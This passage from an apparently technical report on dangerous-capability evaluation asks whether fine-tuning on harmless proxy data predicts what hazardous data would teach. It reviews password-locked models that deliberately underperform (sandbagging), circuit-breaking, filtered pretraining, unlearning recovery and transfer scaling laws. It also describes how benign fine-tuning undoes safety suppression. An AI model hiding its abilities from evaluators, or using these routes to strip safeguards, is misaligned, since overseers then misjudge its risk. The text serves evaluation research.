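- **Weak demonstrations.** When the examples came from a less capable model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own hidden level, and more examples did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of one of Anthropic's evaluations, which had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
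- **Demonstrations the model could not imitate well.** On the task of explaining errors in code, even the reference explanations left a large gap. Explanations from the strong model that had served as the template for the hidden ability closed it, so the content had been there but the examples were a poor fit.
- **Too few successes to reward.** Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming ability, because the locked model still solved an occasional problem. It did much worse in mathematics, where the imitated weak model almost never succeeded. A first round of supervised training on mediocre examples often helped.

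An evaluator whose proxy data comes from a weaker model or a mediocre expert may fail to elicit the latent ability of the model being tested and wrongly conclude that the model lacks it. This error is separate from any caused by what the data omits about the dangerous domain.

The successes may overstate how easily fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues added the password lock, a simple rule, late in training, on top of an ability they had just strengthened. They acknowledge that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. In their toy experiment with very small models, a model locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as one locked afterwards, though the amount was still small.

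### Harder locks

Researchers have since built models that hide their abilities more thoroughly. One kind adds circuit-breaking, which changes a model's internal activity as well as its output. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes starting with a password-locked model and then training its internal representations to differ when the password is absent. This is meant to stop an evaluator from recovering the ability just by nudging the model towards different words.

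On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, prompting can still bring out the hidden answers of circuit-broken models, though less easily than with ordinary locks. On open-ended programming tasks, only further training has succeeded, either on demonstrations of the task or on examples that discourage refusal in general. The success of anti-refusal training makes it a little harder to separate refusals, latent ability and new knowledge. An evaluator who builds a refusal-free baseline may also release some latent ability, leaving less for later domain training to bring out.

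Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that most earlier test models of this sort do not withstand further training, even on unrelated data. They have built newer ones to withstand it.

These cases are all artificial. They support the view that fine-tuning is the best available way to bring out latent ability, and that the training data need not be about the subject in which the ability is hidden. But the models already had the ability in every case, so the results don't show what happens when a model lacks the knowledge.

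### Deep Ignorance: models that never read the material

Studying missing knowledge properly requires training a model from scratch without it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with several 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. The models had the same design but differed in how much text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) the team had removed from the training data.

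The filter began with a list of about 6,000 technical terms. In the strong version, the team discarded every document that contained two or more of them, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. In the weak version, a second program rechecked the flagged documents during the last stage of training and restored many of them. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the cost of training. The team deliberately removed too much, so the filter also discarded a lot of harmless biology.

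The researchers tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge adjacent to hazardous knowledge. They had to repair it first, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other models could answer nearly a third of the questions correctly without seeing the question. They dropped those questions from one version of the test. In another version, the model rates the likelihood of each of the four answers separately, without seeing them side by side.

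| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Answers rated separately | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Weak filter | 34% | 27% | 58% |

Random guessing scores 25 per cent on either biology test. When answers were rated separately, the filtered models therefore showed almost no knowledge that the test could detect, while their general ability was about the same as before. On multiple choice, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that may come from skill at eliminating implausible answers.

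O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered models were just worse at taking tests. They fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects, which they had also filtered. Both models gained about 2 points on the biology questions and stayed roughly 10 points apart, so harmless practice with the format helped slightly but did not supply the missing biology knowledge.

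#### Unrelated text

For comparison, the team applied circuit-breaking to the unfiltered model to suppress its biology knowledge. This model and the filtered one both did badly on the same questions, the filtered model because it had never learned the material and the circuit-broken model because training had made the material hard to access.

Fine-tuning both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats did not change the filtered models' scores. In the circuit-broken model, it quickly undid the suppression and recovered a great deal of knowledge. Before this fine-tuning, an ordinary test would have rated the two kinds of model about equally safe.

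This is the cleanest evidence available that harmless data can undo suppression even when it has no connection to the dangerous subject. Such data doesn't create knowledge of that subject.

#### Related text

The team also tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 scientific papers that accompany WMDP, in two passes totalling about 305 million tokens. The team describes the filtered models as substantially resistant throughout, and estimates that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences that developers apply after training. Mixing Wikipedia text into the papers did not make the attack more effective.

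This result is striking because the papers were closer to the test than any training proxy an evaluator is likely to use. WMDP includes questions based on papers in that same collection. A plausible explanation is that a few tens of thousands of papers can't replace the roughly 35 million documents the filter removed, many of which were harmless but relevant background. The 305 million tokens used for fine-tuning were also less than 0.1 per cent of the original training.

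This does not prove that fine-tuning cannot teach new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run a short attack could run a longer one for little extra money. They think getting good data is more likely to be the obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous data would presumably require rarer expertise. But they add that the relationship between the effort of building such a dataset and the benefit of fine-tuning on it is "not well understood".

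The models were also weak by current standards: even the unfiltered model scored only 43 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. A larger model with broader knowledge of biology might need less text to fill the same gap, since it could infer more of the missing facts.

#### Gains without any true facts

One of the team's failed experiments deserves more attention from evaluators. The team had another AI model rewrite the hazardous-adjacent papers to contain false information, hoping that training on them would further reduce the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This didn't help much, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

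False papers can't have taught the models correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the text made the models more attentive to biological concepts and so better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Training proxies are also full of biological language, so some of the gain from a proxy could have the same cause. Such a gain would not reflect willingness, latent ability or new knowledge, and it would be no use to an attacker. Evaluators can reduce the problem by removing guessable questions, as the team did, but this result suggests that they can't be sure this eliminates it.

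#### Text in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 new questions from biology paper abstracts and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could read and reason about the subject and lacked only the facts.

The circuit-broken models did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit-breaking interferes with how a model processes hazardous text. Combining it with filtering covered both weaknesses, but no defence, including this combination, held up when the team both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstract.

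An attacker who has the hazardous documents may therefore not need to fine-tune on them. How much this matters is debatable because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, the attacker could also just read them. A model helps most when the material is too long or too technical for the attacker.

### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues knew what was missing from their models' training data because they had filtered it themselves. An evaluator with a finished model usually doesn't know whether a low score means that the knowledge is hidden or absent. Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

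Deeb and Roger studied unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. If a model can answer questions again after fine-tuning on the forgotten subject, the fine-tuning may have uncovered the old knowledge or taught it again. To distinguish between the two, they collected facts that are independent of each other, such as the years of unconnected historical events, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest. They fine-tuned an unlearned model on 628 of these facts and tested it on 157 others. The fine-tuning could not have taught the model those 157, so any that it recovered must have been in its parameters all along.

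They reported the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (score of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after fine-tuning) / (score of the original model on the same facts after the same fine-tuning).

For knowledge from the original training, the rate was at least 88 per cent with all three unlearning methods, as long as the method had not badly damaged the model in other ways. Nearly all the supposedly deleted knowledge was therefore still there. The tests included questions on historical dates, general academic questions and a version of WMDP from which the researchers had removed overlapping questions.

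The test also requires checking that the facts are independent. To do this, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for random names and fine-tuned a model on some of them. The model had seen none of them before, and its score on the held-out birthdays never exceeded 31.2 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. When a model doesn't already know the facts, training it on some of them barely helps it answer questions about the rest.

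Results were less clear when the researchers taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to make it forget them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. A model that guesses gets a quarter of the answers right, so a rate that low can mean that almost nothing was recovered. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge more shallowly, making it easier to remove. If so, experiments that teach a model a secret and then hide it may be a poor guide to knowledge from the original training.

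A low recovery rate does not prove that knowledge is absent, because a model might hide each fact in a different way, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tested a moderately hard case by training a model to conceal particular people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Its score on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 83 per cent. The test worked well in this case, but natural cases may differ.

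The method's bigger limitation is that it works for facts but hardly at all for skills. Nobody can divide programming into two halves so that practicing one doesn't help with the other. Evaluators have no equally clean way to tell whether training uncovered an existing skill or taught a new one in cybersecurity or the practical side of laboratory work.

Many proxy tests already resemble this experiment. The evaluator fine-tunes a model on harmless biology and then tests it on separate questions about dangerous biology, so the model is trained on some facts of a field and tested on others. If the two sets are independent and the model is no longer refusing, a large gain mostly reflects latent ability. The evaluator has then learned something valuable about what was already in the model, but very little about what hazardous data would add.

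### When a harmless proxy should predict well

Suppose that the evaluator starts from a refusal-free baseline. Call L the gain from latent ability that fine-tuning releases, and N the gain from new knowledge that hazardous data would teach. Harmless data teaches some share s of that new knowledge, because background science and general skills are part of it. If the gains simply add up, and harmless data releases latent ability as well as hazardous data does, then

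transfer ratio = (L + sN) / (L + N).

When the model already has everything it needs, N is zero and the ratio is 1. When it has no latent ability, L is zero and the ratio falls to s. As an invented example, suppose hazardous training adds 20 points in total and s is 0.2. If 15 of those points are latent ability, the ratio is 16/20, or 0.8. If only 5 are, it is 8/20, or 0.4. The data and the total gain are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the model's prior knowledge.

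So proxies should work better where the model already has the knowledge than where its original training left it out. The evidence fits this fairly well. In the password-locked models, training on examples from one subject unlocked ability in others. In the filtered models, unrelated text and multiple-choice practice did little, and even closely related papers had limited effect. None of these experiments trained the same model separately on harmless and hazardous data and compared the gains, so the prediction remains an inference.

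Some developers filter their training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss and the developers of Evo 2 did with viral genomes. Filtering may well make a model safer, but it also makes a harmless proxy a poorer guide to what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning, because a larger share of that gain has to come from new knowledge. One would expect fine-tuning a filtered model on harmless biology to barely change its score, whether or not hazardous data would make the model dangerous.

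Evaluators in that position can learn somewhat more by putting the relevant text in the prompt. If the model still fails, it lacks some skill or something is still suppressing its ability. If it succeeds, it lacked facts, and the developer should ask how easily an attacker could find them.

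## Scaling laws for transfer: converting proxy data into equivalent target data

The transfer ratio measures a training proxy in test points, and only for one amount of training. Scaling laws are formulas for how a model's performance changes with its size and the amount of training. Researchers who study them often measure transfer in units of data instead, by estimating how much material from the target field a model would have needed to do as well as one trained on other data. If a proxy dataset were equivalent to a million words of hazardous material, an evaluator could compare that with what an attacker might realistically collect.

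### Matching models at equal loss

These laws measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. No model can predict real text perfectly, so some loss always remains, known as the irreducible loss.

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) studied transfer from English to the programming language Python. They trained one group of models on Python alone. They pre-trained a second group on English text and a third on an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages, then fine-tuned both on Python.

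1. Fine-tune an English-trained model on D_F characters of Python and record its loss on Python files it has not seen.
2. Train models of the same size from scratch on more and more Python, and find the amount, D_E, at which they reach the same loss.
3. Subtract the Python that the fine-tuned model did see: D_T = D_E − D_F.

D_T is the effective data transferred, the amount of target data that the earlier training on other data was worth.

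Where Python data was scarce, a simple power law fitted the results:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. "Scarce" means no more than a tenth of the data needed to bring a model within about 1 per cent of the best loss it could reach.

| Earlier training | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
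| Half English, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The exponent β describes how transfer grows with model size. A model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times (10^0.38) as much transferred data. Since β was the same for both kinds of pretraining, Hernandez and colleagues think it depends on the model's architecture and the target, not the source. The exponent α describes how transfer grows with the size of the fine-tuning set. They treat a small α as a sign that the source is close to the target. This closeness is directional, so English could be closer to Python than Python is to English. The constant k sets the overall level of transfer.

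*Scaling Laws for Transfer* also tested whether the benefit of the English text came from stray Python in it. The test mixed a known 0.3 per cent of Python into the text, about as much as would have explained the result by itself. If stray Python had been responsible, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times, so most of the benefit came from the English. Evaluators need a similar check, because hazardous material in a supposedly harmless dataset would make harmless data look like a better substitute than it is.

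### A worked conversion

For a model with 100 million parameters that first trained on English, N^0.38 is about 1,096, and multiplying by k gives 20.8 million. For a fine-tuning set of 1 million characters, D_F^0.18 is about 12.0, so D_T is about 250 million characters. For 10 million characters, D_F^0.18 is about 18.2, and D_T is about 380 million.

| Python used for fine-tuning | Worth of the English training | Worth of the mixed training |
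|---|---|---|
| 1 million characters | 250 million | 870 million |
| 10 million characters | 380 million | 1,080 million |

Using ten times as much Python for fine-tuning increases the transferred data by only half, so the benefit of the English training falls from 250 to 38 times the size of the fine-tuning set. Presumably the first Python examples let the model use what it had already learned from English, while later examples mostly add things that English text doesn't contain.

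Half of the mixed training data was code, so it matched the target much more closely than English alone did, but it was worth only about three times as much. Hernandez and colleagues had expected other programming languages to help more. They concluded that it is best to train on the target itself where possible, and an attacker with hazardous data would presumably do so.

The law is only approximate for any single model. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues found a multiple of about 1,000 from the measured curve, while their fitted constants give about 475.

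The transfer formula is weakest in the case that matters most to an evaluator, where the model has seen no target data. When D_F, the amount of target data, is zero, the formula predicts no transfer, which is clearly wrong. Hernandez and colleagues get around this by setting D_F to one character. For the 100-million-parameter model, the English training is then equivalent to 21 million characters of Python, and the mixed training to 230 million. But they call such estimates speculative, partly because one character is five orders of magnitude below the smallest amount of data they tested.

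### When earlier training hurts

Effective data transferred can also be negative. When trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better without earlier training on English. The English-trained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the Python that normally brings a model of that size close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that the earlier training had set the parameters in ways later training could not fully undo. They did not test whether better training settings would fix it, and large models may behave differently.

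Ossification is probably a minor concern for dangerous-capability tests, which fine-tune large models on small datasets. But it shows that source data can help at one scale and hurt at another. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) finds a similar dependence on quantity in a much simpler statistical model. In that model, combining source and target data gives faster improvement than either alone when the amount of source data is within a certain range.

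### The same conversion within fine-tuning

Hernandez and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch, but evaluators and attackers both start from a finished model. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much hazardous fine-tuning data the proxy data is equivalent to.

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to this setting. If a fine-tuning set contains D tokens from one field and M tokens from other fields, they model the loss in the first field as

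loss = C · (D + k · M^α)^(−b) + E

where E is the irreducible loss, C and b describe how fast the loss falls, and k · M^α is the effective data transferred from the other fields. They fitted this to a model with 3 billion parameters, using 660,000 tokens each of instruction-following, mathematics and code. Taken at face value, their constants mean that 1.32 million tokens from the other two fields were worth about 340 tokens of instruction-following data, 200 of code and 20 of mathematics.

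Those figures, which imply that almost nothing transferred, are unreliable. The amount of other-field data never changed during the runs for a given field, so the fit could not separate k from α. A few hundred tokens is also far too few to detect next to the 220,000 or more that the model always had from the field itself. The same experiments showed that extra instruction-following data improved predictions in mathematics and code, so some transfer did occur.

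The formula still worked well for its intended purpose of choosing how to mix training data. On average, the loss from its mixtures was within 0.66 per cent of the best loss that an exhaustive search found in each field. A scaling law can therefore predict the loss on mixed data very well and still be nearly useless for converting an amount of data from one field into an equivalent amount from another.

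### The transfer gap

How much would an unlimited supply of proxy data help? Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted a law that gives an answer:

loss = (A · p^(−a) + G) · f^(−b) + E

Here p is the amount of source training, f is the amount of target data, and E is again the irreducible loss. As p grows, the term A · p^(−a) shrinks towards zero, leaving G, the transfer gap. No amount of source data removes this part of the loss, but target data can still reduce it, because f^(−b) multiplies everything in the brackets.

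Barnett used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. He fine-tuned 15 of these copies on samples of 10 to 1,100 tokens from five target datasets. The third column below follows from his fitted constants.

| Target dataset | Transfer gap G | Part of the gap left after 1,000 target tokens | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|---|
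| Invented encyclopedia of a fantasy world | 2.57 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.55 | 1.37 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 0.11 | 2.68 |
| New mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.11 | 1.76 |

The largest gap is about 15 times the smallest. The encyclopedia describes people and places that do not exist, so a model can't learn about them from ordinary text. By the last saved copy of Pythia, the source term for the encyclopedia had fallen to about 0.05, compared with a gap of 2.57, so training on additional general text would have made almost no difference. Of the five datasets, the encyclopedia is probably the closest analogue to hazardous details deliberately left out of a proxy.

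The other results make it hard to treat G as a simple measure of distance between fields. Barnett expected the cat genome to have a large gap because it isn't language, but the gap was small. Barnett thinks this is because most of the sequence is unpredictable, so there was little to learn. An evaluator who saw a small gap might therefore conclude that the proxy was good when the target text was only noisy. The gap for the Enron emails, by contrast, is surprisingly large. The emails were in Pythia's original training data, yet their gap is larger than the one for mathematics papers that were not.

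The law itself is also uncertain. On the encyclopedia, a version without the irreducible-loss term predicted unseen results just as well, so the data do not really show how much of the loss is irreducible and how much target data would remove.

### Loss-to-loss prediction

Instead of counting data, some researchers ask how far the loss on one kind of text falls when the loss on another kind falls. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets, one consisting entirely of code and others with little or none. For a model trained on source data and tested on a different target, they found that

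target loss ≈ K · (source loss − E_source)^κ + E_target

E_source is the irreducible loss on the source. E_target is the loss on the target that would remain after unlimited training on the source, so it plays a similar role to Barnett's gap. K is a scale factor, and κ (kappa) is the transfer exponent. If training halves the part of the source loss above E_source, the part of the target loss above E_target falls to 0.5^κ of its previous value, which is 50 per cent when κ is 1 and 71 per cent when κ is 0.5.

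(Papers describe the exponent in opposite ways. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that a κ below 1 brings increasing returns, because each further unit of source loss removed takes away more target loss than the one before. Others call it diminishing returns, because the target loss falls by a smaller percentage than the source loss. Both statements are correct.)

Two of the findings are directly relevant to proxies. Even with unlimited training on a source dataset, a model usually performed much worse on the target than direct training would achieve, even when both datasets were similar collections of general text. When the source had little or no code and the target was all code, further improvements in predicting English improved code prediction less and less.

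Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared pairs of models of the same size trained on equal amounts of different data. The exponents for these pairs were all between 0.88 and 1.13. With 88 runs on one dataset and only 8 on a new one, they could predict the losses of all 88 models on the new dataset almost as accurately as if they had fitted the law to all 88. A law for one field can therefore save most of the training runs in another, but they still needed the 8 runs on the new data.

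#### What moves the line

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 saved models to find out what determines these relationships. Changing the original training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the model's size or training settings had little or no effect, and switching to a very different architecture made only a slight difference.

Evaluators could fit a curve on small models, using little compute, and have some hope that it holds for a larger model with the same training data. But developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data in full, and each uses its own mixture, so a curve fitted on one company's models may well be wrong for another's.

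*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (Li, Bonassi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It trained over 120 models on recordings of the heart's electrical activity, then tested them on other heart datasets and tasks. The transfer exponent was below 1 in nearly every case and depended heavily on the training method. For one architecture, it averaged 0.47 when the models learned by filling in hidden parts of the recordings, and 0.13 when they learned from doctors' labels. Halving the removable loss on the original data would therefore cut the removable loss on a new dataset by 28 per cent with the first method and 9 per cent with the second.

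The same team refitted Hernandez and colleagues' power law to the label-trained models. The exponent on fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59 for tasks close to the original training, and 0.42 for a more distant one. This reversed the pattern in the Python experiments, where a smaller exponent had indicated a closer match. The exponent on model size was negative, so larger models transferred less. An evaluator who applied the formula with its original interpretation could easily mistake the worse proxy for the better one.

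### What an evaluator would have to measure

In a dangerous-capability test, the proxy data is the source and the hazardous data is the target. The starting point should again be the refusal-free baseline.

| Quantity | Meaning for the evaluator | Hazardous material needed |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer exponent κ, for a single model on two kinds of text | How quickly loss on hazardous text falls as loss on proxy text falls | For scoring only |
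| Effective data transferred | How much hazardous data the proxy training is worth | For scoring and training |
| Transfer gap | What unlimited proxy data would still leave unlearned | For scoring and training |

Effective data transferred has one clear advantage over the transfer ratio. Let g(D) be the gain from training the baseline on D tokens of hazardous data. A proxy worth D_T tokens gives a gain of g(D_T), and an attacker who has D_H tokens gets g(D_H), so

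transfer ratio = g(D_T) / g(D_H).

The same measurement therefore applies to attackers with different amounts of data. If the proxy data is equivalent to a million tokens of target data, a test that uses it overstates what an attacker with half a million target tokens could gain from fine-tuning and understates what an attacker with 50 million could gain.

Drawing the curve g requires training on hazardous data, which the evaluator is using a proxy to avoid. The loss-to-loss curve for a single model is easier to get, because an outside body could hold the hazardous text and return only the losses. That curve would measure how well proxy training prepares a model to predict hazardous text, but not how much better an attacker could do by training on the text itself.

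Experiments of this kind need little computing power. Barnett estimates that all 750 of his fine-tuning runs used less than a millionth of the computation that went into Llama 3 70B, a large open-weight model released in 2024. He also needed only 1,100 tokens of text, about two pages. A cleared laboratory could probably fit a rough law with a small hazardous sample, although extending it from two pages to a much larger dataset would be risky. For expensive data, Hernandez and colleagues similarly suggest fine-tuning on 1 per cent and then 10 per cent of what is available before deciding whether to collect more.

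### Calibrating on harmless pairs of fields

An evaluator with no hazardous data could fit the law to pairs of harmless fields, with one field in each pair standing in for the proxy and the other for the hazardous material. The evaluator could train on both fields, measure the actual transfer between them, and assume that transfer from the real proxy to the hazardous material behaves similarly.

Some of the law's constants seem stable enough to estimate from harmless pairs of datasets. Across Barnett's five datasets, the exponent on source training had a standard deviation of about 9 per cent of its average. For the transfer gap, the figure was 85 per cent, the highest of any constant in the law. An evaluator can therefore use harmless pairs to estimate roughly how fast the benefit of more proxy data wears off, but they are a much weaker guide to how much will remain unlearned, which is the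 more important number.

Choosing comparable pairs is also difficult. The evaluator needs fields that are about as far apart as the harmless and hazardous material, and Barnett's wrong guess about the cat genome suggests that intuition is a poor guide to distance. The direction of transfer also matters. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) gives each ordered pair of imaging fields its own coefficient, so the first field can help the second more or less than the second helps the first. An evaluator would need a similar table covering many pairs of language fields.

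A harmless field deliberately withheld from a model may be a better substitute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) withholds medical text and measures the effect by matching losses, but in units of computation instead of data. For the largest models, removing whole medical documents had the same effect on medical loss as cutting training computation by a factor of about 30. Removing individual medical tokens wherever they appeared was equivalent to a cut by a factor of more than 7,000. The difference suggests that the models learned a great deal from scraps of medical text in unrelated documents. If the same holds for dangerous subjects, scattered fragments in a training proxy could teach a model more than their small volume suggests.

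Calibration on harmless pairs is probably worth doing if evaluators report a range instead of a single figure. They can check the method by leaving out one pair, predicting its transfer from the others, and measuring the error. The pairs should include some like the invented encyclopedia, whose target contains facts absent from the source, because a proxy is most likely to fail in those cases. For a release decision, the cautious choice is to assume that the hazardous pair is at the bad end of the range. If a government laboratory could then measure even one hazardous pair, the result would show whether the range was realistic.

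### Loss and task success

Two models can have the same loss without having learned the same things. Suppose a hazardous document has 1,000 tokens, of which 990 are ordinary scientific prose and 10 contain the detail an attacker lacks.

| Version of the model (invented numbers) | Loss on the 990 ordinary tokens | Loss on the 10 critical tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.00 | 6.0 | 2.04 |
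| After proxy training | 1.50 | 6.0 | 1.545 |
| After hazardous training | 1.55 | 1.0 | 1.545 |

The proxy training and the hazardous training count as equal under the equal-loss method, even though the proxy-trained model still gives each critical token a probability of about 0.2 per cent and the model trained on hazardous data gives it about 37 per cent. The Python results may have a milder form of this problem, because Python files contain English comments and names, which training on English would help a model predict even if it learned nothing about programming.

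Evaluators could reduce the problem by measuring loss only on the tokens that matter. Brandfonbrener and colleagues do something similar on multiple-choice tests by counting only the loss on the correct answer. Their predictions for a larger model were off by 1 to 2 per cent on a test of common sense, but by 10 to 18 per cent on a test of elementary science.

Even a well-chosen loss may not track success at a task. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that one model's loss on a set of science questions followed the expected curve, although its accuracy never rose above guessing. Falling loss can therefore be an early sign of an ability that test scores don't yet show, but we can't use it to predict whether or when the ability will become useful. In one case among the genome models discussed below, loss fell but the useful prediction barely improved.

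The language models used to fit these laws are also small by current standards. The largest that Hernandez and colleagues trained was roughly a hundredth the size of GPT-3. Barnett fitted his law to a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted theirs to models with at most 1.7 billion. The training data was mostly general text, mathematics and code. None of the laws covers reinforcement learning, so evaluators who train that way cannot use them to convert proxy data into an equivalent number of target tokens.

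## Transfer between neighbouring fields in language models

Many researchers have trained a model in one harmless field and tested it in another, measuring transfer by task scores instead of loss. If they also train a copy of the model on the target field, they can compare the two gains to get a transfer ratio without using any hazardous data.

The published ratios range from nearly 0 to nearly 1, sometimes within a single experiment. Much of this variation seems to depend on what the model lacked before training.

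### An early control: text from an irrelevant field

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, a language model that is tiny by current standards, on text from one of four fields (biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews). They then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of a classification task from the same field.

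An improvement might come from more training on any text, so the researchers repeated the procedure with text from a field that shared little vocabulary with the task, such as Amazon reviews for the biomedical tasks. The scores below are F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and false answers.

| Task | No extra text | Text from the same field | Text from an irrelevant field |
|---|---|---|---|
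| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Purposes of citations in computing papers | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Relations between terms in computing papers | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Partisan news articles | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| Topics of news articles | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness of product reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
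| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Training on irrelevant text lowered the score on five tasks and left one unchanged. It raised the score on the two computing tasks, by 27 and 54 per cent of the gain from training on computing papers. Without this control, readers would have credited that whole gain to the subject matter. Some of the changes are probably noise, since the partisan news test had only 65 articles and the citation test had 139 examples.

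Text from the right field could also fail to help. When the team trained RoBERTa on the text behind the medical-abstracts task and then fine-tuned it on chemicals and proteins, the model scored 80.4, worse than with no extra text. Both datasets are biomedical, but they apparently differ enough that training on one prepares the model poorly for the other.

With only 500 labelled sentences from medical abstracts, however, the model scored slightly higher after training on 27 megabytes of text from the same source as the task (83.4) than after training on 47 gigabytes of general biomedical papers (82.5). An attacker with a little material from the target itself could therefore do better than an evaluator with a very large collection from a neighbouring field.

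### Reinforcement learning in one field, tests in another

Recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. (A "base" model has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in answering questions.) They trained four copies, each on 5,000 problems from a different field, and tested every copy in all four fields. The last four columns below show each copy's gain in a field divided by the gain of the copy trained on that field.

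| Target test | Gain from the target field | Maths training | Science training | Logic training | Puzzle training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 25.7 points | 1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Graduate-level science | 27.3 points | 0.33 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Logic | 76.6 points | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Puzzles | 26.7 points | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the first maths scores of the four runs already ranged from 36.4 to 41.8 per cent. But the asymmetry is far too large to be noise. Logic training was almost as good for mathematics as mathematics itself, while mathematics did little for logic. (The logic problems were all of one type, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie.)

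Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar division using six fields and 3,000 examples from each. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, comparing training on single fields with training on a mixture of all six. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily after training on other fields. Performance in logic, reading data tables, and predicting what a program does without running it improved mainly after training on data from the same field. Within mathematics and programming, training on other fields raised scores more on easier tests than on harder ones.

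Both teams suggest that the models' original training explains this. The models had probably been trained on a great deal of mathematics and science, so almost any practice in reasoning could bring out ability they already had. But their training had included few logic puzzles, so they had to learn that skill. Neither experiment varied the original training, so this remains a conjecture, though it agrees with the results on password-locked and filtered models.

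#### Supervised training can do damage

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two main forms of fine-tuning using the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning and solutions written by a larger model, and another by reinforcement learning on the final answers.

| Test (per cent correct) | Before training | Supervised, maths only | Reinforcement learning, maths only |
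|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Supervised training helped with science and planning but made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. A low score after supervised training on a proxy may therefore reflect damage from the training rather than a lack of ability. Testing the same copy on a few ordinary tasks would help reveal such damage.

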